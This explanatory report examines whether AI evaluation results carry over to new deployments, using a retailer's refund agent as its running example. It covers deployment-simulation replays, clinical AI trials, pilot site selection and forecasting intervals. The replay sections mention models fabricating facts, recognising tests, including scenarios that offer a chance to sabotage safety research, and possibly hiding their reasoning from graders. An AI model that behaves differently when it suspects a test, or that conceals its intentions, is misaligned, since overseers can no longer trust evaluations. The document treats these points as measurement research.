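Conversations also change while one model is in use. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions may have caused some of this variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

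OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used the method for a later release and acknowledged "significant biases" in some estimates. In the replay, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had produced false alarms. *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the card, argues that a developer who hasn't had time to investigate such a flaw should assume the worst. That seems right for a decision about release, because the suspected flaw may explain all of the increase or hardly any of it.

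### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. In every group of ordinary tests, it classified at least 98.9% of conversations as tests. The ordinary tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Replaying real traffic therefore seems to remove most of the difference that the S node at the decision represents.

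That check replayed GPT-5.2 on its own earlier conversations. In most replays, a different model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it looked, and that regenerating up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. If B replays conversations from one vendor's agent to test another vendor's, it should check again whether the candidate takes them for tests.

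Some situations look like tests even in realistic surroundings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a close imitation of the coding agent Claude Code and ran it on ordinary tasks from their institute. Even the best model picked out the test only 62% of the time when shown one of these runs beside a real one. But the models could still tell that a scenario was a test when it gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion distorts the results less if the same task would also raise it in real use. For B, replayed everyday claims should be convincing, but an elaborate fraud written for a test may not be.

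### Replaying someone else's conversations

An outside evaluator, or a retailer with few records of its own, has to replay conversations from another source. Williams and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 while using much older models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 11 or 35, and one off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 8 or 49.

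Results on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less only 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing, but B would often choose the wrong agent if it relied on such evidence.

Old conversations predict some misbehaviours much less accurately than the averages suggest. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report errors about 37 times as large for the six misbehaviours most closely tied to agents as for the rest. The same article gives an average error of 3.6 times for a group of eight misbehaviours that includes all six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. Larger errors for these six are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample have at most two user messages, unlike an agent's long tasks.

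A's refund conversations would probably suit B better than general chat from 2023 would, provided they include enough disputed claims.

### Simulating the tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but a refund agent also looks up orders and pays out money. Connecting an untested agent to the live payment system could cause the losses the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model make up the tools' responses.

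They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to an agent built on GPT-5.4. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources. When the simulator had all of them, the figure rose to 49.5%, no better than guessing.

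Passing that test doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, since a simulation could fool the judge and still change how often the agent misbehaves. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks was a more direct check, and it gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the live rates.

The simulator is least reliable when the candidate does something B's current agent has never done, such as checking the courier's delivery scan. The original conversation doesn't contain the scan, so without read-only access to the courier's system, the simulator has to make one up. Whether the claim looks honest then depends on the invented scan.

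Customer-service companies already use simpler versions of these tests. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its agents with simulated conversations, in which tools that would change a customer's records return made-up responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. Nubank uses the tests to decide which versions of an agent are ready for customers, and relies on live results to decide whether to deploy them.

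### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's regular ways of measuring alignment. All the published tests of the method's accuracy are on OpenAI's own models. Sheahan and Carroll also replayed WildChat with models from three other companies, but had no live rates to compare the results with.

The method can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million. The graders also detect deception partly by reading the model's written reasoning, which will stop working if models learn to hide their intentions.

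Each replay covers only one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. It may help more with refunds, because a good refund decision can take several steps. If the candidate asks for a photograph, the replay ends before the customer sends one, gives up or complains.

Finally, a misbehaviour rate doesn't measure decision quality. An agent might politely refuse an honest customer's claim without doing anything on OpenAI's list. B could have auditors judge the replayed decisions against its refund policy, which would give the same kind of success rate as A's 88%. The financial effect is harder to estimate, because if the current agent refused a claim that the candidate would approve, B's records show only what happened after the refusal.

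## Pilot deployments and field trials

A pilot can supply all three factors of the transport formula at once. Real customers bring the claims, the agent decides them in its working software, and the retailer sees what the decisions cost. A pilot at B would therefore be the best single piece of evidence about B. But B's managers will mostly read about pilots at other companies that wanted the agent and whose staff knew their managers were watching.

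### Sites that volunteer

Results from sites that volunteer early for a program can be misleading. The company Opower sends households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analysed 111 randomized trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million US households. Allcott used detailed records from the first ten trials to predict the savings in the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. Power companies in environmentally minded areas had joined first, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also tended to start with the households that used the most energy, so savings fell as they expanded.

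Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, explains why this bias is hard to notice. Researchers choose the sites before they randomize, so a trial can be unbiased for its own sites and still be wrong about others, and its results won't show the error. Ten successful pilots at retailers that were eager for the agent may all share this bias, and an eleventh pilot at another eager retailer would add little evidence about B.

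An unusually good site can also make a tool look less useful than it would be elsewhere. Penda Health, a private clinic network in and around Nairobi, has tested a language-model tool called AI Consult in two large studies. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, but the clinician makes every decision. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, calls Penda's focus on quality "uniquely strong". Penda's good software and training probably made the tool easier to introduce. But earlier automatic reminders and other improvements had already raised adherence to guidelines to over 90%, compared with a national average of 40%, so the AI had less to improve.

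### Extra attention from staff

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first study. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues, a difference that chance could explain. Penda's managers saw that clinicians were ignoring many red alerts that were generally sound. They began weekly coaching, told clinicians how they compared with their peers in resolving alerts, and praised those who did well. Over the next seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 12.7% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It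 stayed at about 40% among their colleagues, for whom the tool ran silently.

Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but engineers had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month. Chance alone would produce a change this large in the effect on treatment errors about 7% of the time.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a second study, which tested whether patients did better. It started four days after the first ended, and Penda added no incentives to use the tool.

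| | First month | Next seven weeks | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 28 February | 1 March to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Encouragement | Initial training | Coaching, individual scores and praise | Nothing added |
| Main measure | Treatment errors in the records | Treatment errors in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Reduction with AI Consult | 4.3% | 12.7% | 23% in the odds |
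| 95% range | 11.1% reduction to 3.0% increase | 6.8% to 18.3% reduction | 45% reduction to 8% increase |

Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. It happened to 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 others. The 23% reduction appears only after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. Case mix probably explains the reversal. Agweyu and colleagues randomized 103 clinicians, which didn't balance the two groups of patients across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, and at another only 90 of 675 did.

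Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans in the records when clinicians had the tool. But better records don't guarantee better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) tested a similar tool at two clinics in Nigeria. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the plans made with AI help, while physicians who had examined the same patients on site saw little or no improvement. A refund auditor who reads only the agent's file could likewise overrate the agent's decisions.

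The second Penda study may also understate what the tool can do, because some clinicians in its comparison group had probably used AI Consult during the first study. Korom and colleagues found that users learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of these users' visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics in the second study, although each clinic's result was very uncertain. The clinics' odds ratios typically differed from the average by a factor of about 1.25, but the data are also consistent with almost no variation or with a factor of nearly 2. All 16 clinics belonged to one network, so their similarity is weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a rural public clinic. Researchers quoted in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world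 primary care trial* say that richer countries need their own evaluation.

If A's managers coached staff throughout the pilot, B should ask for results from an ordinary month afterwards, when nobody was paying special attention.

### Cases left out of a pilot

Korom and colleagues analysed about 45% of the 87,931 visits that Penda recorded during the first study. They left out visits such as telephone consultations, dental visits and routine baby checks. The second study excluded, for good ethical reasons, patients who needed emergency treatment and those too impaired to consent, so its results don't cover some of the patients for whom a mistake would be most serious. Bouyamourn notes that medical trials also often exclude older people and patients with other common illnesses.

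An agent's record can leave out hard cases because the agent passes them to staff. In a Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the AI must send complex cases and those with conflicting information to a physician. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the AI's record covers only the cases it kept. Suppose a refund agent passes 15% of claims to staff and gets 95% of the rest right. If a second deployment receives a similar mix of claims but has no staff to take the difficult ones, and the agent gets half of those right, its success rate there will be about 88%.

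Participants may also withhold cases. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a repeat that METR reported in February 2026, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though chance could explain that difference. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI may well have helped most with those tasks, so the estimated time savings were probably too low. Randomly assigning the remaining tasks couldn't correct for the missing ones.

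### From a pilot to full scale

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared two sets of trials of "nudges", which are small changes, such as rewording a letter, to encourage people to act. Nudges raised the share of people who acted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, and by an average of 1.4 points in 126 trials by two large, government-scale US programmes, covering 23 million people.

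The gap between nudges' effects in published trials and their effects at scale is weak evidence that nudges stop working at scale. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of it to selective publication, made worse by small trials, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges. Vendors' case studies can have the same bias. Suppose ten retailers pilot an agent that is no better than their staff, and each pilot's estimate has a standard error of 3 points. The vendor will want to publish the best of the ten results, which will show an improvement of about 4.6 points on average.

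A programme's results can also depend on who runs it. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold and colleagues (2018) compared schools where a charity hired extra teachers on short contracts with schools where the government did. Pupils' test scores rose only under the charity.

Some problems appear only when many people use a system at once. AI Consult responded quickly in tests before its launch at Penda. When dozens of clinicians started using it, it slowed down so much that its feedback often came too late, and engineers had to rewrite part of the software. A refund pilot that handles 2% of claims wouldn't reveal this problem.

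A pilot might also be too small for customers to adapt to the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent approves any claim that mentions a broken seal. Few customers will discover this during a small pilot. Once the agent handles every claim, a single post on a discount forum could change the mix of claims within days.

### Outcomes seen for only some decisions

A retailer usually learns more about the refunds it pays than about those it refuses. If it pays a false claim, the courier may later prove that the parcel arrived, but if it refuses an honest customer who doesn't appeal, it may never learn of its mistake.

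A's audit found 40 wrong approvals and 80 wrong refusals among 1,000 claims. Suppose A had run no audit, but had eventually discovered all 40 wrong approvals. The agent refused 200 claims, 30 customers appealed, and 24 of them won. A would know of 64 mistakes and might report a success rate of 93.6% instead of the true 88%. Anywhere from none to all of the 170 customers who didn't appeal could have been wrongly refused, so A can conclude only that the success rate is between 76.6% and 93.6%.

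Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem with bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. If a judge jails a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial. They used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. The additional defendants whom lenient judges release show how some of those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. A retailer that assigns claims to its staff at random could use differences in their leniency in the same way, though not for claims that even its most lenient employee refuses.

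Patients' behaviour can be a misleading substitute for the missing outcome. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere after receiving an inappropriate medicine, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. Patients may simply have wanted a prescription. Someone who treated visits to other clinics as a sign of failure would have concluded that inappropriate prescribing was better. Appeals could mislead a retailer in the same way because, like reviews, they don't reveal undeserved refunds.

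### The Epic sepsis model

An older case shows how staff can affect the apparent accuracy of a prediction. Epic, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model ranked a stay with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the study's alert threshold, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

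Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined when the original model made its predictions. The model did about as well as guessing when they counted only predictions made before clinicians began to act on a suspicion of sepsis. It had apparently relied on signs of the clinicians' suspicion, such as the tests they ordered.

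These models are much simpler than today's agents, so their accuracy doesn't indicate how accurate a current system would be. But a refund agent could depend on staff in the same way. If experienced employees at A add notes to suspicious claims before the agent reads them, their judgment will look like the agent's in the pilot results. At B, where nobody writes such notes, the agent may miss the same kind of fraud.

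### What a record without failures shows

Vendors often report that a pilot had no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

If an agent makes no errors in 300 cases, the upper limit on its true error rate is about 1%. An agent with a higher error rate would get all 300 cases right less than 5% of the time.

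But suppose only three of the 300 claims were high-value disputes. The limit for such disputes is then about 63%. If they make up a tenth of B's claims, a 63% failure rate on them would mean failures in 6.3% of all B's claims, more than six times the limit the 300 cases seemed to give. B should therefore ask how many cases of each important kind the pilot included.

The calculation also depends on someone noticing every failure. At Penda, pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained a treatment error. Their agreement score was 0.22, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, the upper limit roughly doubles.

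Finally, the agent must stay the same. If the vendor changed the model after the first 200 cases, only the last 100 are direct evidence about the new version, and the limit rises from 1% to 3%.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions. A physician approves each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

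If the physicians find no failures, the upper limit is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The first stage can therefore detect common mistakes but will probably miss uncommon ones:

| True rate of serious mistakes | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

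These figures apply to the AI's own proposals. If a physician corrects a prescription in the first stage, the patient is safe, but the AI has still made a mistake. Anyone who later wants to reduce the physician's role needs a record of those corrections.

Whether a limit of 0.6% is low enough depends on the harm. Bad advice about an acne cream will usually cause irritation or delay better treatment, so 60 such cases among 10,000 patients may be tolerable, but 60 dangerous drug interactions would not be. The limit is also much higher for rare kinds of patient. If ten of the first 500 patients had another skin disease that looked like acne, even a perfect record would leave a limit of 26% for patients like them.

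A perfect record in the acne pilot would not set a numerical limit for other conditions. An AI that treats depression would meet different patients, choose among different drugs and make mistakes with different consequences, so all three factors of the transport formula could change. Some skills might carry over, such as checking for allergies or noticing that a patient has contradicted an earlier answer. That would be a reason to start a pilot for another condition, but physicians should again review every prescription, starting with the first patient.

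The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla permission for 12 months, limits it to the services in its proposal, and bars it from suggesting that the state endorses its product. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists separate new pilots for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy.

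Doctronic's refill pilot comes closer to counting each kind of case separately. It covers 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that, so success with blood pressure drugs doesn't shorten the review of antidepressants. If the first 250 renewals in a class include no failures, the upper limit on that class's failure rate is about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Even so, the pilot would be weak evidence about new prescriptions, because in a refill a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug.

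### What randomization adds

A trial needs a comparison group to show whether patients do better with the AI than with a doctor, because counting mistakes doesn't show this. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded.

Even in a randomized trial, the two groups can affect each other. Suppose the agent takes half of A's claims, so the staff have twice as long for each remaining claim and their success rate rises from 80% to 84%. If the agent gets 88% right, the trial will show an advantage of 4 points. If A later gives the agent more claims and dismisses enough staff that the rest are as rushed as before the trial, the agent's advantage will be 8 points. The trial correctly measured the advantage while the workload was divided, but A's managers wanted to know what it would be after the staff cuts.

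Trial participants may also be exposed to the other group's conditions. In the second Penda study, a software error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult, and 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording who actually used the AI but still basing the main comparison on the original assignments, because clinicians who chose to use the tool might differ from those who didn't.

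The guidelines also recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. Penda's 12.7% reduction in treatment errors meets this threshold (p = 0.001), but its 10.3% reduction in errors in ordering tests doesn't (p = 0.034). Finding out whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as finding the effect itself. A trial just large enough to show that an agent outperforms A's staff will therefore usually be too small to show whether it does so on both routine and disputed claims, which B needs to know.

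The guidelines suggest stating the scope of a result in a standard sentence that names the people and task, the AI, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For the second Penda study, the sentence would read roughly: "Among consenting patients without emergencies at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025, giving clinicians AI Consult with GPT-4o changed the odds of treatment failure within 14 days by an estimated −23% (range −45% to +8%), compared with the same record software without the tool."

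Under the guidelines, researchers should add that any wider conclusion needs further evidence. B can ask the vendor for a sentence in the same form describing A's pilot, then compare each part with its own plans.

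## How to design evidence that transfers

A retailer that runs a pilot can make the result much more useful to others by planning for them from the start. If A never records which claims lacked a photograph, for example, B can't find out later. Someone who wants evidence about an agent to carry over can work through eight steps:

1. State the claim about the target deployment in a form that could turn out to be wrong.
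2. Draw the suspected differences between source and target in a selection diagram.
3. Record the effect modifiers that those differences involve.
4. Report results for each type of case as well as on average.
5. Vary on purpose whatever will be different in the target.
6. Publish a forecast for the target before anyone tests the agent there.
7. Check the forecast on a small sample of the target's own cases.
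8. Decide in advance which changes will call for a new test.

### Stating the claim and finding the differences

The prediction that an agent "will do well at B" is too vague for any result to contradict. Reynolds recommends writing the prediction as a single sentence that names the system, the cases, the outcome and the period. For B, it might read: "From January to June, this version of the agent, working without a supervisor, will decide at least 80% of B's refund claims correctly under B's policy."

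B's managers may not know all the differences that belong in the diagram, because some exist only in the habits of their staff. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to find them. A team interviews the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by its decisions, and reads the organisation's policies and logs. It then turns the interviewees' concerns into things that someone could measure, and writes these up in a short document called a Context Brief.

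In one invented example, a rail operator with 1,000 employees wants software to rank applicants for control-room jobs, with a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about them. Staff ask whether the tool will save time or create extra work, so the team lists productivity as something to measure. The brief also describes a way harm could occur, in which recruiters under time pressure accept the top-ranked applicants by default. Nobody knows how often recruiters overrule the ranking, or whether anyone records it. Testing the ranking software alone couldn't answer either question.

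At B, a few interviews might reveal that staff phone customers before refusing expensive claims, though no written policy mentions it. That would add a node to the part of the diagram that shows the consequences of a refusal. Holmes and colleagues suggest using language models to summarise documents, but they expect unwritten habits will usually come out only in conversation. They acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills for this work and keep incomplete or outdated records. Their example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that the process leads to better decisions.

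### Recording and varying what might matter

A's records need a column for each suspected difference between A and B. If phone calls matter at B, A should record the value of each claim and whether anyone contacted the customer. A should then publish the success rate for each type of claim, with the number of claims behind it, so that B can reweight the results.

Some differences between A and B never occur naturally at A. If B has no access to courier scans, A can run the agent a second time on the same claims without the scans and have auditors mark both sets of decisions. This doesn't affect customers, because A acts only on the first decision. It is also more precise than comparing two separate groups of claims, because both runs include the same easy and hard claims.

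Reynolds adds that developers should not use such alterations to tune the agent. Otherwise, they may fix the agent for one alteration and learn nothing about similar ones. The evidence held back for the final test should also match the claim. To support a claim about later months, A should hold back evidence from later months, and to support a claim about another office, someone has to run the whole procedure there.

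### Choosing where to run pilots

A can't easily vary its own refund policy or its customers, so learning about those features requires pilots at other retailers. Economists have studied how to choose pilot sites, though mostly for social programmes rather than AI agents.

Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, considered a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. An earlier experiment had tested it on one migration route in Bangladesh. They had to choose a few more routes for experiments, then use the results to decide which of several hundred routes should get the programme. To describe how the effects on different routes were likely to be related, they gave equal weight to an economic model fitted to the first experiment and to the assumption that similar routes have similar effects. They then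 looked for the routes where experiments would most improve the later decisions as a whole.

The best sites were fairly typical, because a result from an unusual route is little help in predicting results on the others. They were often not the sites where the programme looked most promising. Experiments are also most useful when the right decision is uncertain in many places. In Pakistan, the best pair of sites gave only 8% more benefit than the worst pair across all routes, but 41% more across routes where the programme had a 25% to 75% chance of being worthwhile.

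Simpler methods did badly. Gechter and colleagues predicted the results of choosing sites at random, then offering the programme everywhere if the average effect exceeded the cost and nowhere otherwise. With one random site, they predicted almost no benefit from the experiment. They predicted that choosing the most promising sites instead, and applying the same rule, would do harm in Bangladesh unless the experiment included at least three sites.

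These comparisons overstate the case against random choice. The all-or-nothing rule is crude, and much of the loss from choosing promising sites disappeared when the decision-maker allowed for how unusual those sites were. The researchers also calculated every benefit from the same assumptions they had used to pick the best sites, so their method was bound to come first.

*AExGym* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing test sites, using results from microcredit trials in seven countries. It used the effects at a few chosen sites to predict whether the effects at the other sites were positive or negative. Choosing sites at random led to more correct predictions than D-optimal design, which picks the sites that let a linear model estimate its coefficients most precisely. Predictions also kept improving as more random sites were added, but stopped improving with the optimal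 design. A likely reason is that the design is optimal only if the linear model is right.

Wang and colleagues also tested methods for finding the site with the largest effect. When the methods could try 64 of 95 microcredit sites, random choice came closest on all four outcomes, which included profit and household consumption. With only 16 tries, it came closest on two. In data from a US health survey, every method that learned from earlier results beat random choice. Random choice therefore seems a good default when many sites are available and there is no trusted model of how they differ.

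The best choice also depends on what others have already studied. *From Local to Global* repeated the same natural experiment on families in more than 100 combinations of country and census year. The single sample that best predicted the others was the United States in 1980, which was in the middle of the range of national and family characteristics. When evidence from other sites already exists, the study instead recommends adding a site as unlike them as possible, because predictions are least reliable there. Physical distance was a poor guide to likeness, since it had no significant relation to prediction error for countries less than about 10,000 kilometres apart.

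Sometimes B already suspects how it differs, for instance because it sees more fraud than any retailer that has tried the agent. In Bouyamourn's method for this situation, the planner names a direction in which the target may differ and a limit on how far. The method chooses sites that are as close as possible to the worst target within that limit.

In a simulation based on a class-size experiment in Tennessee, each method chose from 40 schools to predict the average effect at 35 others. With no shift between the two groups, the average error was 0.40 test-score points for the worst-case method, 0.37 for a method that picks the sites closest to all the candidates, and 1.63 for random choice. When Bouyamourn made the 35 schools two standard deviations more disadvantaged, the errors were 2.21, 6.95 and 7.30, in the same order. But the worst-case method used the true direction of the shift,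 so the simulation doesn't show how well it works when the planner guesses the direction wrong.

| How to choose sites | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Many pilots are possible, and nobody knows which features matter | A handful of random sites may all be unusual |
| Representative sites | There is money for one or two pilots, and many retailers will use the results | Unusual retailers learn little |
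| Deliberately diverse sites | Several similar retailers have already run pilots | The sites may differ only in ways that don't matter |
| Worst-case sites | Planners know in which direction the target is likely to differ | The target differs in another direction |

The number of pilots matters too, because each extra site adds fixed costs and leaves money for fewer households. Gechter and colleagues had a budget for two sites each in Bangladesh and Pakistan, with 2,000 households at each site. The predicted benefit started to fall at the fifth or sixth site in Bangladesh and at the third in Pakistan.

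### Forecasting the result at a new site

Suppose five retailers have run pilots of the refund agent, with success rates of 92%, 88%, 90%, 74% and 86%. The mean is 86%. The standard deviation between sites is 7.1 points, so the standard error of the mean is 7.1 / √5 = 3.2 points. With only five sites, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from about 77% to 95%.

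That interval is for the average of all such retailers. B is one more retailer, and its own result could be well above or below the average. The standard error for a single new site combines both sources of uncertainty:

√(7.1² + 3.2²) = 7.7 points

Multiplying by 2.78 gives 21.5 points each way, so the interval for B runs from about 65% to the ceiling of 100%.

This calculation assumes that the sites are exchangeable, meaning that B's managers had no reason beforehand to expect any of the six, including their own, to do better than another. Pilots at unusually eager retailers would break that assumption. The calculation also assumes that success rates roughly follow a bell curve, which five results can't confirm. Without the bell curve, exchangeability implies only that B is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth. B then has a two-in-three chance of scoring between 74% and 92%,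 and a one-in-six chance of scoring below 74%.

The calculation also ignores sampling error within each site, which hardly matters if each pilot audited 1,000 claims. If each audited only 50, chance would account for about half the variance between the five results, and the true success rates would differ less than the results do.

More pilots would not narrow the interval for B much. With 50 pilots and the same spread, the interval for the mean would shrink to 84–88%, but the interval for B would still run from about 72% to 100%. *From Local to Global* found the same pattern in real data. Even with 142 samples and about 10 million observations, its intervals for a new country remained wide because the effect itself varied from place to place. Better information about each place would narrow them.

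The five pilots show how much such information could help. Suppose each retailer had also reported its share of disputed claims:

| Pilot | Success rate | Disputed claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 9% |
| 2 | 88% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 14% |
| 4 | 74% | 60% |
| 5 | 86% | 26% |

The success rates of A's agent, 95% on routine claims and 60% on disputed ones, would produce almost exactly these results. That would explain the fourth pilot. B has the same share of disputed claims, so it should then expect about 74% instead of 86%. With only five sites, the match could still be a coincidence, so A and the other retailers should check this explanation against the success rates for each type of claim.

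*From Local to Global* also suggests that a new experiment is necessary only if the interval includes the value at which the decision would change. Without the figures on disputed claims, B's interval includes the 93% that its staff get right, so B should test the agent. If its staff got only 60% right, B could reasonably adopt the agent without a trial.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, give a way to forecast errors that doesn't need a bell curve. It takes data from several settings, uses each one to predict each of the others, and records how large the errors were. If the settings are exchangeable, the spread of those errors is a guide to the error in the next setting. For predictions made from one setting at a time, an interval that leaves out the same share of the recorded errors at each end has a guaranteed probability of at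 least:

(share of errors inside the interval) × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

With five pilots, even an interval from the smallest recorded error to the largest is guaranteed to contain a new buyer's error only two times in three. A 90% guarantee requires at least 19 pilots. The guarantee weakens if future buyers differ from the pilot sites. If some kinds of retailer could be up to twice or half as common among the buyers as among the pilot sites, 19 pilots guarantee only about 78%.

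Andrews and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of people who had said how much money they would accept in place of a gamble. Two machine-learning algorithms predicted these answers better than economic models in 38 of the groups when trained on data from the same group. When they were trained on one group and tested on another, the upper end of their error range was about twice that of the economic models.

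The difference was large when the groups had considered different gambles, and it nearly vanished when they had all considered the same ones. The machine-learning methods worked for new people but did badly on new kinds of gamble. A vendor that forecasts B's results with a flexible model fitted to A's claims should expect the same weakness, and should be least confident about claims unlike any that A received.

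### Checking the forecast with local cases

The vendor should publish its forecast before B tests the agent, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. B can then audit a small sample. If the forecast is 74% and the agent gets 60 of 100 claims right, the 95% interval is roughly 50% to 70%, so the forecast has failed. If the agent gets 71 right, the result is consistent with the forecast, although the true figure could still be as low as 62%. B would have to audit about 600 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of 5 points.

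Reynolds describes a more demanding local study for a hypothetical law firm in Ontario. The firm wants software that searches a legal database and drafts short memos, which a lawyer checks line by line. It would use the software for only two kinds of question: whether a dismissal clause is enforceable and how much notice an employee is owed.

The firm sets up the software with old files and saves later ones for the test. It takes 200 requests of each kind, with no more than one from any client file. Before seeing any memo, two lawyers independently list the court decisions that each memo must cite. The software then drafts two memos for each request, one with irrelevant cases added near the top of its search results. Different lawyers check the two memos, and scorers who don't know which version they are reading look for defects before and after the check.

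The firm also fixes its rule in advance. It will accept the software for a kind of request if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 3% of the checked memos are defective and none contains a citation that leads nowhere. It will reject the software if the defect rate is clearly above 3% or such a citation remains. Anything else counts as unresolved. Reynolds's made-up results include all three verdicts:

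| Requests | Defective drafts, of 200 | Defective after checking | 95% limit on the defect rate | Citations that lead nowhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause | 38 | 1 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Dismissal clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 | 18 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

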